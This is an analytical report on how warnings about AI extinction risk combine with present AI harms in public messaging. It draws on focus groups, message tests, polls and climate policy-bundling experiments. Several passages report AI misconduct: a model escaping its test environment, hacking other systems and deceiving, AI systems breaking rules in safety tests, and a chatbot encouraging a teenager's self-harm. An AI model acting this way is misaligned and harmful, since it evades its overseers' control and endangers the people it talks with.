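The extinction claim resembles popular stories, which makes it easy to understand but also easy to dismiss. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, an analysis of American focus groups on deepfakes, names three films that portray AI as a threat to all of humanity: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In Rethink Priorities' survey, only 2.9% of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, including one who thought that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Others may have thought the same but given a reason that sounded more respectable.

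Present harms usually belong to a different kind of story, in which a greedy company cuts corners. The focus-group analysis describes a frame that could include both present harms and extinction, "Pandora's Box", in which science releases problems that nobody foresaw or can control. The opposite frame, "Social Progress", in which technology improves life, dominated the group of engaged citizens, so an advocate can't assume that an informed audience will have "Pandora's Box" in mind.

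### Two opposed predictions

Adding present harms seems to do most for centrality and fit with experience, and to put consistency most at risk. Two opposite predictions follow.

One argument for combining present harms with extinction risk is that the harms make the extinction claim more believable. A listener who accepts that a company released a chatbot it couldn't control, and then hears that the same company is building something more powerful, treats the first case as a small version of the second. The speaker also gains credibility from having been right about something the listener could check.

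The second prediction is that hearing about present harms and extinction together makes people believe the extinction claim less than if they had heard it alone, and trust the rest of the message less too. Extinction would sound like a film plot next to a refused loan, and a speaker who moved from one to the other would seem to be saying whatever would frighten people. A parent might feel that an advocate has used a child's death to promote a cause.

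Researchers could test whether mentioning present harms changes belief in extinction by telling some people about extinction alone and others about both, then asking everyone how likely they think extinction is. Asking only how worried people are wouldn't be enough, because averaging can lower overall worry without changing belief in extinction.

### The distraction hypothesis

Most of the public argument has been about the reverse effect, that of extinction talk on present harms. According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings about extinction draw attention and resources away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) traces this hypothesis through the press and blogs. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, argued that technology companies use extinction talk to look safety-minded and so ease pressure to fix present problems, and that politicians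 use it to hide their own failures.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and suggests that the purpose of the 2023 pause letter may have been distraction. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened company profits. AlgorithmWatch compares the letter to Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed transport system that it says he used to undermine a high-speed rail plan in California. Such a motive would be hard to prove, but it is much easier to test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms.

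In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

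In each study, Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as an existential risk. A second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing style between the groups as small as possible.

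The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, in points on the scale, with P values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by luck. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

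| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, out of 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened, out of 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only clear result is an increase. Critics could point to the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which is larger than any other change in the table but just misses statistical significance. It fits the contrast prediction, since a deepfake may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the drop didn't reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Study 3 is therefore the better measurement, though it included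 no Britons.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and that existential harms were less likely. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of both about the same. Similarly, in surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a quarter of Americans said that human extinction would be neither good nor bad. Advocates therefore can't rely on every listener to see that extinction is worse than the other harms on a list.

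Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and was a prominent supporter of the distraction hypothesis, said when the article came out that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual minds, but notes that it leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Legislators have limited time, so extinction risk could still displace other harms from their agenda even if it doesn't reduce survey respondents' concern about them. Still, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

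In Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, each group read about one kind of risk or about benefits, and none saw a mixed message. A University of Zurich press release quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is a reasonable opinion, but the experiments didn't test it. An umbrella message depends on whether hearing about present harms makes extinction more believable. Hoes and Gilardi discuss the reverse, how extinction headlines affect views of present harms, and a result in that direction doesn't guarantee the same result in the other.

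### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some of the most relevant evidence on mixed messages. It describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show which passages they like or dislike.

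The researchers expected that they would have to start with people's current concerns about AI and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophe. The narrative they ended up recommending has four stages:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: a real case of an AI system acting outside its limits.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
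4. Government action: six policies, including tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

The second stage was missing in July, when the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced them with a plain account of an AI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect. People now heard about something that had happened instead of conjecture, and many were horrified. Most of them had not known about it.

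The July result is a problem for the simpler version of the first prediction. If credibility spread easily from present harms to extinction, the concerns about jobs and children should have made catastrophe plausible to conservatives. They didn't, even though widespread worry about children gave the speaker a good start. The evidence that seems to have helped was of an AI system doing something its makers had not wanted and could not immediately prevent. In Benford and Snow's terms, the researchers stopped relying on the speaker's credibility and relied on empirical credibility instead.

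YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* loosely fits this pattern. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Many things besides who gives the warnings could explain the difference.

In August, people brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. They apparently used these stories to make sense of the incident, whereas Rethink Priorities' few science-fiction sceptics had used fiction to dismiss the whole subject. But the August script probably prompted these references by acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

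That change to the script is one of several that could explain the improvement. The researchers removed the company heads, added the incident, admitted the resemblance to science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had done poorly, with the claim that it is dehumanizing. No control group heard the July script in August, and no group heard about the incident without the present harms, so the tests can't show whether the first stage was needed. People in focus groups also hear each other's reactions, and a few confident speakers can influence the rest. The tests are useful for finding ideas about what to say, but they are poor evidence of how much difference it makes.

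In July, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants companies to report incidents may not need anyone to believe that AI could cause extinction. That belief is probably necessary for an advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence, but a ban was not among the six policies.

### Sequences and lists

Engagious recommends a particular order as well as a particular mixture, and the two are easy to confuse. The invented five-harm message from the town meeting is a flat list. An advocate could shuffle its items without losing anything except a little drama. In a sequence, each item gives the listener a reason to believe the next one:

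> A chatbot talked a teenager into self-harm, and AI systems have broken the rules in safety tests. The companies that made them didn't intend either. Now the same companies want to build machines smarter than all of us. If they can't control those machines, everyone could die. Congress should ban such machines until scientists agree they are safe.

This message mentions a present harm mostly as evidence. It leaves out loans, deepfakes and jobs because none of them leads as directly to the next sentence. It ends with one request, since the advocate hasn't promised to do anything about chatbots, which a parent in the audience may well notice.

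The Engagious script opens with complaints about data centers, privacy and other issues that have no bearing on whether AI could escape control. These complaints were meant to get the audience to listen. Only the step from the real incident to future catastrophe works as evidence.

Sivanathan and Kakkar found that the order of a drug's side effects made no significant difference, but this finding applies to lists. Dry mouth is not a reason to expect liver failure, so their participants had no argument to follow in either order.

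A sequence has drawbacks too. If a listener rejects one step, the later steps lose their support, whereas one weak item in a list need not undermine the others. A listener might, for example, see no similarity between a badly behaved chatbot and a machine that resists control. A sequence also depends on the audience following it to the end. Reporters and people on social media will quote the sentence about everyone dying, and readers who see only that sentence will miss the steps before it.

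Research published in 2026 comes close to testing these ideas. Coleman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans that resembles a short sequence. They asked participants how likely human extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Considering the smaller disaster first made extinction seem more deserving of action, the opposite of the contrast prediction. But both disasters were imaginary and involved deaths, so moving from one to the other was much easier than moving from a loan to extinction. When participants then weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues, the two groups gave it about the same priority.

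In one part of the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, conducted between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles that covered both catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI, the theme closest to the extinction claim, were inconclusive. The researchers included this group only to check that a text could change opinions at all, so no group read about catastrophic risks alone.

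A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could write one set of sentences about present harms, a real incident and extinction. One group would read them in sequence, a second would read them in scrambled order, and a third would read only the sentences about extinction. Researchers would need to ask separately how likely people think extinction is and where they rank it among other issues, because Coleman and colleagues' participants changed their answers to only one of these questions.

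## Which AI harms move people in message tests

Campaigners have to choose their words before that experiment is done. Many rely on message tests, in which researchers show people possible messages and record their responses. In a detailed American test from October 2025, messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. This gives advocates some guidance on which single harm to name, but much less on whether to name several.

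### Four kinds of message test

| Test | What participants do | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff | Repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets | Which messages people prefer to others | Whether any of the messages changes a mind |
| Forced choice | Choose between two opposing statements | Which side people take when they can't agree with both | What people think if neither statement fits their view |
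| Randomised exposure | Read one message or none, then answer questions | How much a message changes people's answers | Which part of the message made the difference |
| Dial test | Turn a dial while they listen | Which passages people like or dislike | Whether their opinions change afterwards |

A message can do well in one kind of test and badly in another. Nearly everyone already agrees that companies shouldn't sell chatbots that harm children, so a message saying so might win a MaxDiff test and easily beat its opposite in a forced choice. But it might have no effect in a randomised test, because people who read it would give much the same answers as people who didn't. An unfamiliar claim about extinction could do worse in the first two tests and still change more minds in the third.

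Researchers can measure a message's effect only by randomising who sees it. Assigning people to groups by chance makes the groups similar on average before anyone reads anything. A control group that sees no message shows what people would have said without it.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the October 2025 test, using MaxDiff with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

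Each participant therefore saw 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times across the sample. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. Every question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores average about zero, and some message has to come last even if all 18 are excellent.

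| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation | Strong among people aged 65 and over and among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Mainly Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | Low, mostly because of one message | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
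| Inequality | Low | Stronger among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among the youngest adults but did not rank near the top in any group. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

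Each theme was tested with only three messages, so the differences between themes are less certain than 3,500 appearances per message might suggest. One mental health message was a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Different wording could have changed the extinction theme's score too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children beat the other themes regardless of wording.

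Jobs ranked highest, but the ranking doesn't show that people in focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs may therefore win agreement but prompt few calls to Congress unless it explains what Congress could do.

In polls that ask people directly about their concerns, loss of control of AI worries them about as much as its effects on jobs or relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The MaxDiff results suggest that people nonetheless find loss of control a poor reason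 to sign a petition.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with the three psychological barriers already described: people avoid thinking about death, have poor intuition about compounding growth, and have nothing personal to compare extinction with. The first comes from terror management theory, the idea that people who are reminded of their own death defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. The third comes from the finding in memory research that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves.

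The paper acknowledges that no experiment has tested these explanations for AI specifically. Its own results fit poorly with the idea that people simply avoid the subject of death, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and focus groups discussing harm to children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves. Poor intuition about growth might explain why people doubt the extinction claim, but not why inequality and mental health also did badly.

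Personal comparison fits the results best, since most people know somebody with a job or a child, but inequality also affects many people and did poorly. Part of the explanation may simply be that in October 2025 many people probably thought extinction was unlikely, and an unlikely danger is a weak reason to contact a politician.

Search data point the same way, though Trippenbach and colleagues call them only illustrative. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

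The authors anticipate the objection that nuclear war also threatens humanity, yet it moved the public in the 1980s. They reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By the same reasoning, extinction messages could work better as people hear about real AI systems escaping their makers' control. The test took place before the incidents of 2026, so its ranking of extinction messages may be out of date.

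All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one is at the campaign agency Blue State and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends starting with jobs and children, then steering public pressure towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits and testing before release. The ranking supports that strategy. But the authors take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

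The larger limitation is that the test asked participants which message they found most compelling, and people are not always good at predicting what would make them act. The test had no control group and didn't record whether anyone signed anything, so the ranking doesn't show whether the jobs messages changed many minds or none.

### Jobs and worker protection in the Blue Rose survey

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 people which of two priorities mattered more for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to out-innovate the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Helping workers was chosen by 58% and the incentives by 20%, while 22% weren't sure, according to the firm's March 2026 slides,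 *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*.

*Polling as Propaganda* is a hostile review by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid technological change. ITIF mainly objects that the survey posed false choices, with no option for someone who believes that new technology raises living standards for workers and companies alike. It also thinks that loaded language about a "rigged" economy primed people to give alarming answers, that the slides confuse worry about prices with worry about AI, and that the exercise exists to find rhetoric that helps Democrats.

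The objection about false choices is sound. Each option also combines several things, so a person who chose to help workers might have wanted health care, new jobs or lower profits for technology companies. A campaign can't tell from the 58% which of these to ask for.

The complaint about priming is weaker. The phrases that ITIF quotes about a rigged system and a stacked deck come from the commentary on the slides. Blue Rose did ask people whether America is rigged for the elite, and 64% agreed, but that survey was in December 2025, three months before the questions about AI and jobs. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future development. But the same slide has a question about AI's long-term impact on society that offered more answer options, and there pessimists outnumbered optimists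 by 39% to 18%. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single question.

Some of the survey survives ITIF's criticism because it doesn't depend on a choice between two options:

- 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 79% that young people would find fewer jobs.
- 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year. People worry more about what AI will do to the labour market than about their own household.
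- AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. A firm looking for a winning AI message had little reason to invent so low a ranking.

Comparisons between voter groups are also fairly reliable, because everyone read the same loaded question. Helping workers was the most popular option among Harris voters (67%), swing voters (56%) and Trump voters (50%).

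Even these questions can inflate concern. Blue Rose also asked people about losing a job within a year for any reason, and 52% were concerned, four points fewer than when asked about losing one to AI. Losing a job for any reason includes losing it to AI, so concern about it should be at least as common. Mentioning AI seems to have made job loss sound more worrying.

ITIF concedes that economic insecurity is real and that people's worries about technology deserve attention. Its strongest complaint about the content is about a claim in a sample video script that AI is "projected to eliminate 75%" of jobs within five years. ITIF says mainstream economic research comes nowhere near that figure. The slides describe in-survey experiments with more than a thousand videos, in which populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. These experiments come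 closer to measuring a message's effect than a forced choice does, but they measure support for a party, which could rise without anyone becoming more willing to regulate AI.

The survey suggests that job loss is a widespread worry. It doesn't compare messages about jobs with messages about extinction or bias, so it doesn't show that job loss is the best worry to build a campaign on.

### People who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

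The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

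These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% (4 in 73) of everyone else. Both percentages are rough because of rounding, but they are close. A campaign that persuaded many more people to expect extinction might therefore gain very few who would vote on the issue.

The title's "don't care" is too harsh, because voters could pick only two priorities and some may rank AI third. Voters can also believe in a danger but doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Jain argues that danger remains theoretical until voters see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. One piece of evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported bans in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed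 to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

### Polls since September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and polls that month found high levels of fear. Common Dreams reported that 63% of Americans fear AI could end humanity (*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Landymore described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity (*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). YouGov reported growing concern alongside hopes for the technology (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

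Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A larger share, 86%, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since March, so the warnings seem to have had less influence on how people see AI in their own lives.

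Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more: 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This fits the MaxDiff test, in which weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk. Advocates warning about catastrophe may do better to start with what people could do with AI, though people convinced of that danger might want tighter limits on access to AI rather than a ban on building it.

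Polls about priorities are less encouraging for campaigners. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in deciding how to vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran.

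AI's salience of 6% in June isn't comparable with the 35% in October, because The Argument let people name two issues, while the October survey let them name many. The five October percentages add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these five issues. AI was well behind the others even when people could name it without giving up another issue.

In the same survey, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About as many gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration, but twice as many gave it to lowering the cost of living. In other polling, Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new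 high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) shows that prices became an even more dominant concern in October.

About 4 in 10 voters on election day called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for everything else, including health care, the war and AI.

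The autumn polls therefore show widespread fear of AI and strong support for rules, but AI was still far from most voters' top concern. Its importance to voters may well have grown since June, but none of these polls repeated The Argument's question about the top two issues, so they can't show by how much.

None of the six themes in the MaxDiff test was about data centers, so the test can't show how a message about them would rank. EconoTimes cites a Gallup poll in which 30% of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote.

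### Why a ranking can't settle the question of combining

Participants in the MaxDiff test ranked messages that each covered one theme, so the result doesn't show that an umbrella message should include jobs and children and leave out extinction. A harm that is a weak reason to act on its own might still strengthen a message about something else, for instance by showing why a faulty chatbot matters to more than one family.

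Market researchers use people's choices among single items to estimate how many would find at least one item in a package appealing. Suppose that 40% of an audience responds best to jobs, 35% to children and 25% to extinction. A message with all three contains everybody's favourite, so by this method it would reach the whole audience. The calculation assumes that listeners respond to their favourite item and ignore the rest. If they average the items instead, as the drug and smoking studies suggest, the other two weaken the effect of each person's favourite. We can't tell from the ranking alone which of these would happen.

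The existing experiments on AI don't fill this gap. Hoes and Gilardi had proper control groups but never combined extinction risk with present harms, and Engagious combined them but had no control group.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that could settle the question needs five groups, with chance deciding who goes into which:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Extinction alone | The extinction claim, with reasons to believe it |
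| Present harms alone | Job loss and harm to children |
| Flat list | Job loss, harm to children and extinction, with nothing to connect them |
| Ordered sequence | The same three harms, each as a reason to believe the next claim |
| No message | A text of the same length about something unrelated |

The sequence could read like this invented example:

> Employers already replace office staff with AI, so we know it can do skilled work. A chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, which shows that its makers can't always control it. Now they want to build AI smarter than any of us, and if they can't control that, it could kill everyone. Ask your representative to support a regulator that can block dangerous AI.

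The flat list would use the same facts in a different order, without the linking phrases. All four messages should end with the same request, or differences in support could come from the request instead of the harms. A request for a regulator that can block products fits harm to children and extinction risk well, but job loss less well. A request for a ban on superintelligence would favour the messages about extinction.

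If every message has the same number of words, the group that reads only about extinction gets a fuller explanation of it. That is realistic, but if the flat list does worse, the cause could be the extra harms or the shorter explanation of extinction. Adding a sixth group that reads only the list's sentence about extinction and the request would help separate these causes.

Researchers should write at least three versions of each message, since the AI therapist line shows how much damage one bad sentence can do. They should also choose a few main outcomes in advance:

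- Belief: how likely participants think it is that AI will cause human extinction.
- Severity: how dangerous they think AI is overall.
- Salience: where they rank AI among eight or ten current issues.
- Policy support: whether they favour the regulator, and separately whether they favour a ban on superintelligence.
- Action: whether they click a real link to write to their representative.
- Recall: what they think the speaker claimed and what the speaker asked for, in their own words.
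- Political side: which party they think the speaker supports.

People who don't know which message a participant read should score the recall answers. Asking again a week later would be useful, because someone who hears a message at a town meeting and calls Congress about it usually does so after the meeting. The group with no message has nothing to recall, but it provides the baseline for most of the other outcomes.

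The number of participants depends on how small an effect researchers want to find. For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size, as in the drug experiments. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. The percentage rows below use the equivalent formula for yes-or-no outcomes.

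| Difference to detect | People per group | All five groups |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 393 | 1,965 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| d = 0.1, with four planned comparisons | 2,230 | 11,150 |
| 60% recall the request instead of 55% | 1,530 | 7,650 |
| 5% click the link instead of 4% | 6,740 | 33,700 |

The pooled effect in the drug experiments was 0.285, but those participants were rating the side effects they had just read about. One short message is likely to have less influence on a person's view of AI policy, and two messages that both mention extinction may differ only slightly in their effects. A sample of 2,000 people may therefore be too small. It is safer to plan for an effect of 0.1, which would be a difference of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

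The row with four planned comparisons is the most useful for this question. Researchers would compare extinction alone with both the flat list and the sequence, and the flat list with both the sequence and present harms alone. Four comparisons give four chances of a false positive, so each needs a stricter threshold and more people. The total of about 11,150 is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 across their three experiments. Researchers would need to recruit more people to allow for those who drop out before the second round of recall questions.

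Researchers would need a much larger sample to find out whether the effect differs between kinds of listener, such as people who already believe the extinction claim and people who don't. If each group makes up half of the sample, detecting a gap of 0.1 between their responses takes four times as many people. Researchers would also need to ask about that belief some days beforehand, so that the question doesn't affect how people respond to the message.

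Results would be most informative if the outcomes diverged. If the flat list lowered the overall danger rating but left belief in extinction unchanged, listeners would probably be averaging the harms. If the sequence raised that belief and the list didn't, the connections between the harms would explain the increase. If both combined messages raised policy support but fewer people could say what the speaker wanted, a campaign would have to decide whether it needed favourable polls or phone calls.

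A survey would still overestimate how well long messages work, because researchers pay participants to read to the end. People scrolling on a phone may stop after the first sentence, which in the invented sequence is about office staff. A field experiment could show the same messages as online advertisements in randomly chosen towns and count the letters each representative receives.

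## What combined messages did for climate and disarmament campaigns

Nobody has yet run an experiment on combining extinction risk with other AI harms in one message. Campaigners on climate change and nuclear weapons faced a similar choice between one issue and several, but their experience is only an analogy. The climate experiments mostly tested combinations of policies, not combinations of warnings. The disarmament movement of the 1980s did warn that everyone could die, but there is no control group to compare it with.

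### Adding jobs and housing to climate policy

In February 2019 two members of Congress introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution that called for clean energy within ten years and millions of well-paid jobs. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested whether adding economic and social policies to climate policy increases support. They ran two conjoint experiments on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans, who judged whole packages of policies chosen at random from a list of 40 climate, social and economic policies. Because the packages were random, the researchers could estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support on average.

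According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Common Dreams (2020), adding economic policies to a climate package, such as a job guarantee or retraining for fossil fuel workers, raised support by an average of 12 percentage points. Adding social policies, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, raised it by an average of 11 points. The additions worked especially well among people of color. Democrats liked the economic policies more than Republicans did, but these policies didn't turn Republicans against the package. Government-run health insurance for everyone and free college raised support overall but lowered it among Republicans.

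The researchers also tested the reverse combination. In May 2020, they asked 1,049 Americans about pandemic spending packages. Including wind and solar power raised support by 8.5 points, again without reducing support among Republicans.

Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) give a reason to expect such results. Fossil fuel companies will describe any climate reform as a burden on people with low and middle incomes, so a package that visibly helps those people gives its supporters an answer. They also write that combining policies expands support "even among Republicans", while the summary makes the weaker claim that economic measures don't drive Republicans away.

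### Bundles that lost support

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, got less encouraging results. In 2021 they randomly divided 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative, into five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone, including a carbon tax that returns the money to taxpayers. The other groups rated the same policies, each with another policy attached. Ratings ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

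| What people rated | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 | – |
| With social justice | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| With roads, bridges and railways | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| With a pause on new environmental regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

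The liberal and conservative columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative, while the last column includes them. Only the drops of 0.05 and 0.08 are statistically significant.

The social justice policies, such as reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities, reduced support among conservatives without increasing it among liberals. Pausing environmental regulations, which was meant to attract conservatives, halved the gap between the two sides, but only because liberals liked the package less. Even people who were somewhat conservative became less supportive.

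Marshall and colleagues suggest negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to what we dislike than to what we like, as the explanation. Averaging explains the drug advertisements fairly well but is less convincing here. If conservatives had averaged the two policies, a popular item like better roads should have raised their rating well above 0.44, but it was 0.45. Marshall and colleagues also conclude that people don't seem to search a package for something they support and ignore the rest. This is evidence against the market researchers' calculation, in which a message about jobs, children and extinction reaches everyone who likes any one of the three.

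The two climate experiments disagree most about economic additions. The later result has a standard error of 0.02, so the true effect could be as large as about 0.04 in either direction, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment's gain of 12 points. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* says that the later experiment found a similar pattern to the first, with differences too small to be significant, and that campaigners may just need to pick the right issues. The economic policies also differed. The first experiment included a job guarantee and counted a minimum wage among its social policies, while the second averaged together higher taxes on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option and unionized clean energy jobs.

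The method may also matter. Conjoint experiments usually show packages side by side, and Weaver and Garcia found that people add up the items when they compare two packages but average them when they see only one. Marshall and colleagues showed one pairing at a time because that is closer to how the public encounters a policy. An AI campaign that wants to know how people will respond to a single leaflet should probably give Marshall and colleagues' result more weight.

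### A benefit in a package and a harm in a warning

Adding a policy such as affordable housing to a climate package offers voters something they may want even if they doubt the climate forecasts, and they will get it if the package passes. This doesn't carry over to adding extinction risk to a message about other AI harms, because people then have one more claim to accept and get nothing from hearing it if they doubt it.

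The closest AI equivalent to the climate packages is the offer to the warehouse union, in which the group asked for both a ban on superintelligence and bargaining rights. The first climate experiment gives some support to that kind of frame extension. It provides much less evidence about the five-harm message from the town meeting, which lists dangers and offers people only a way to make companies pay.

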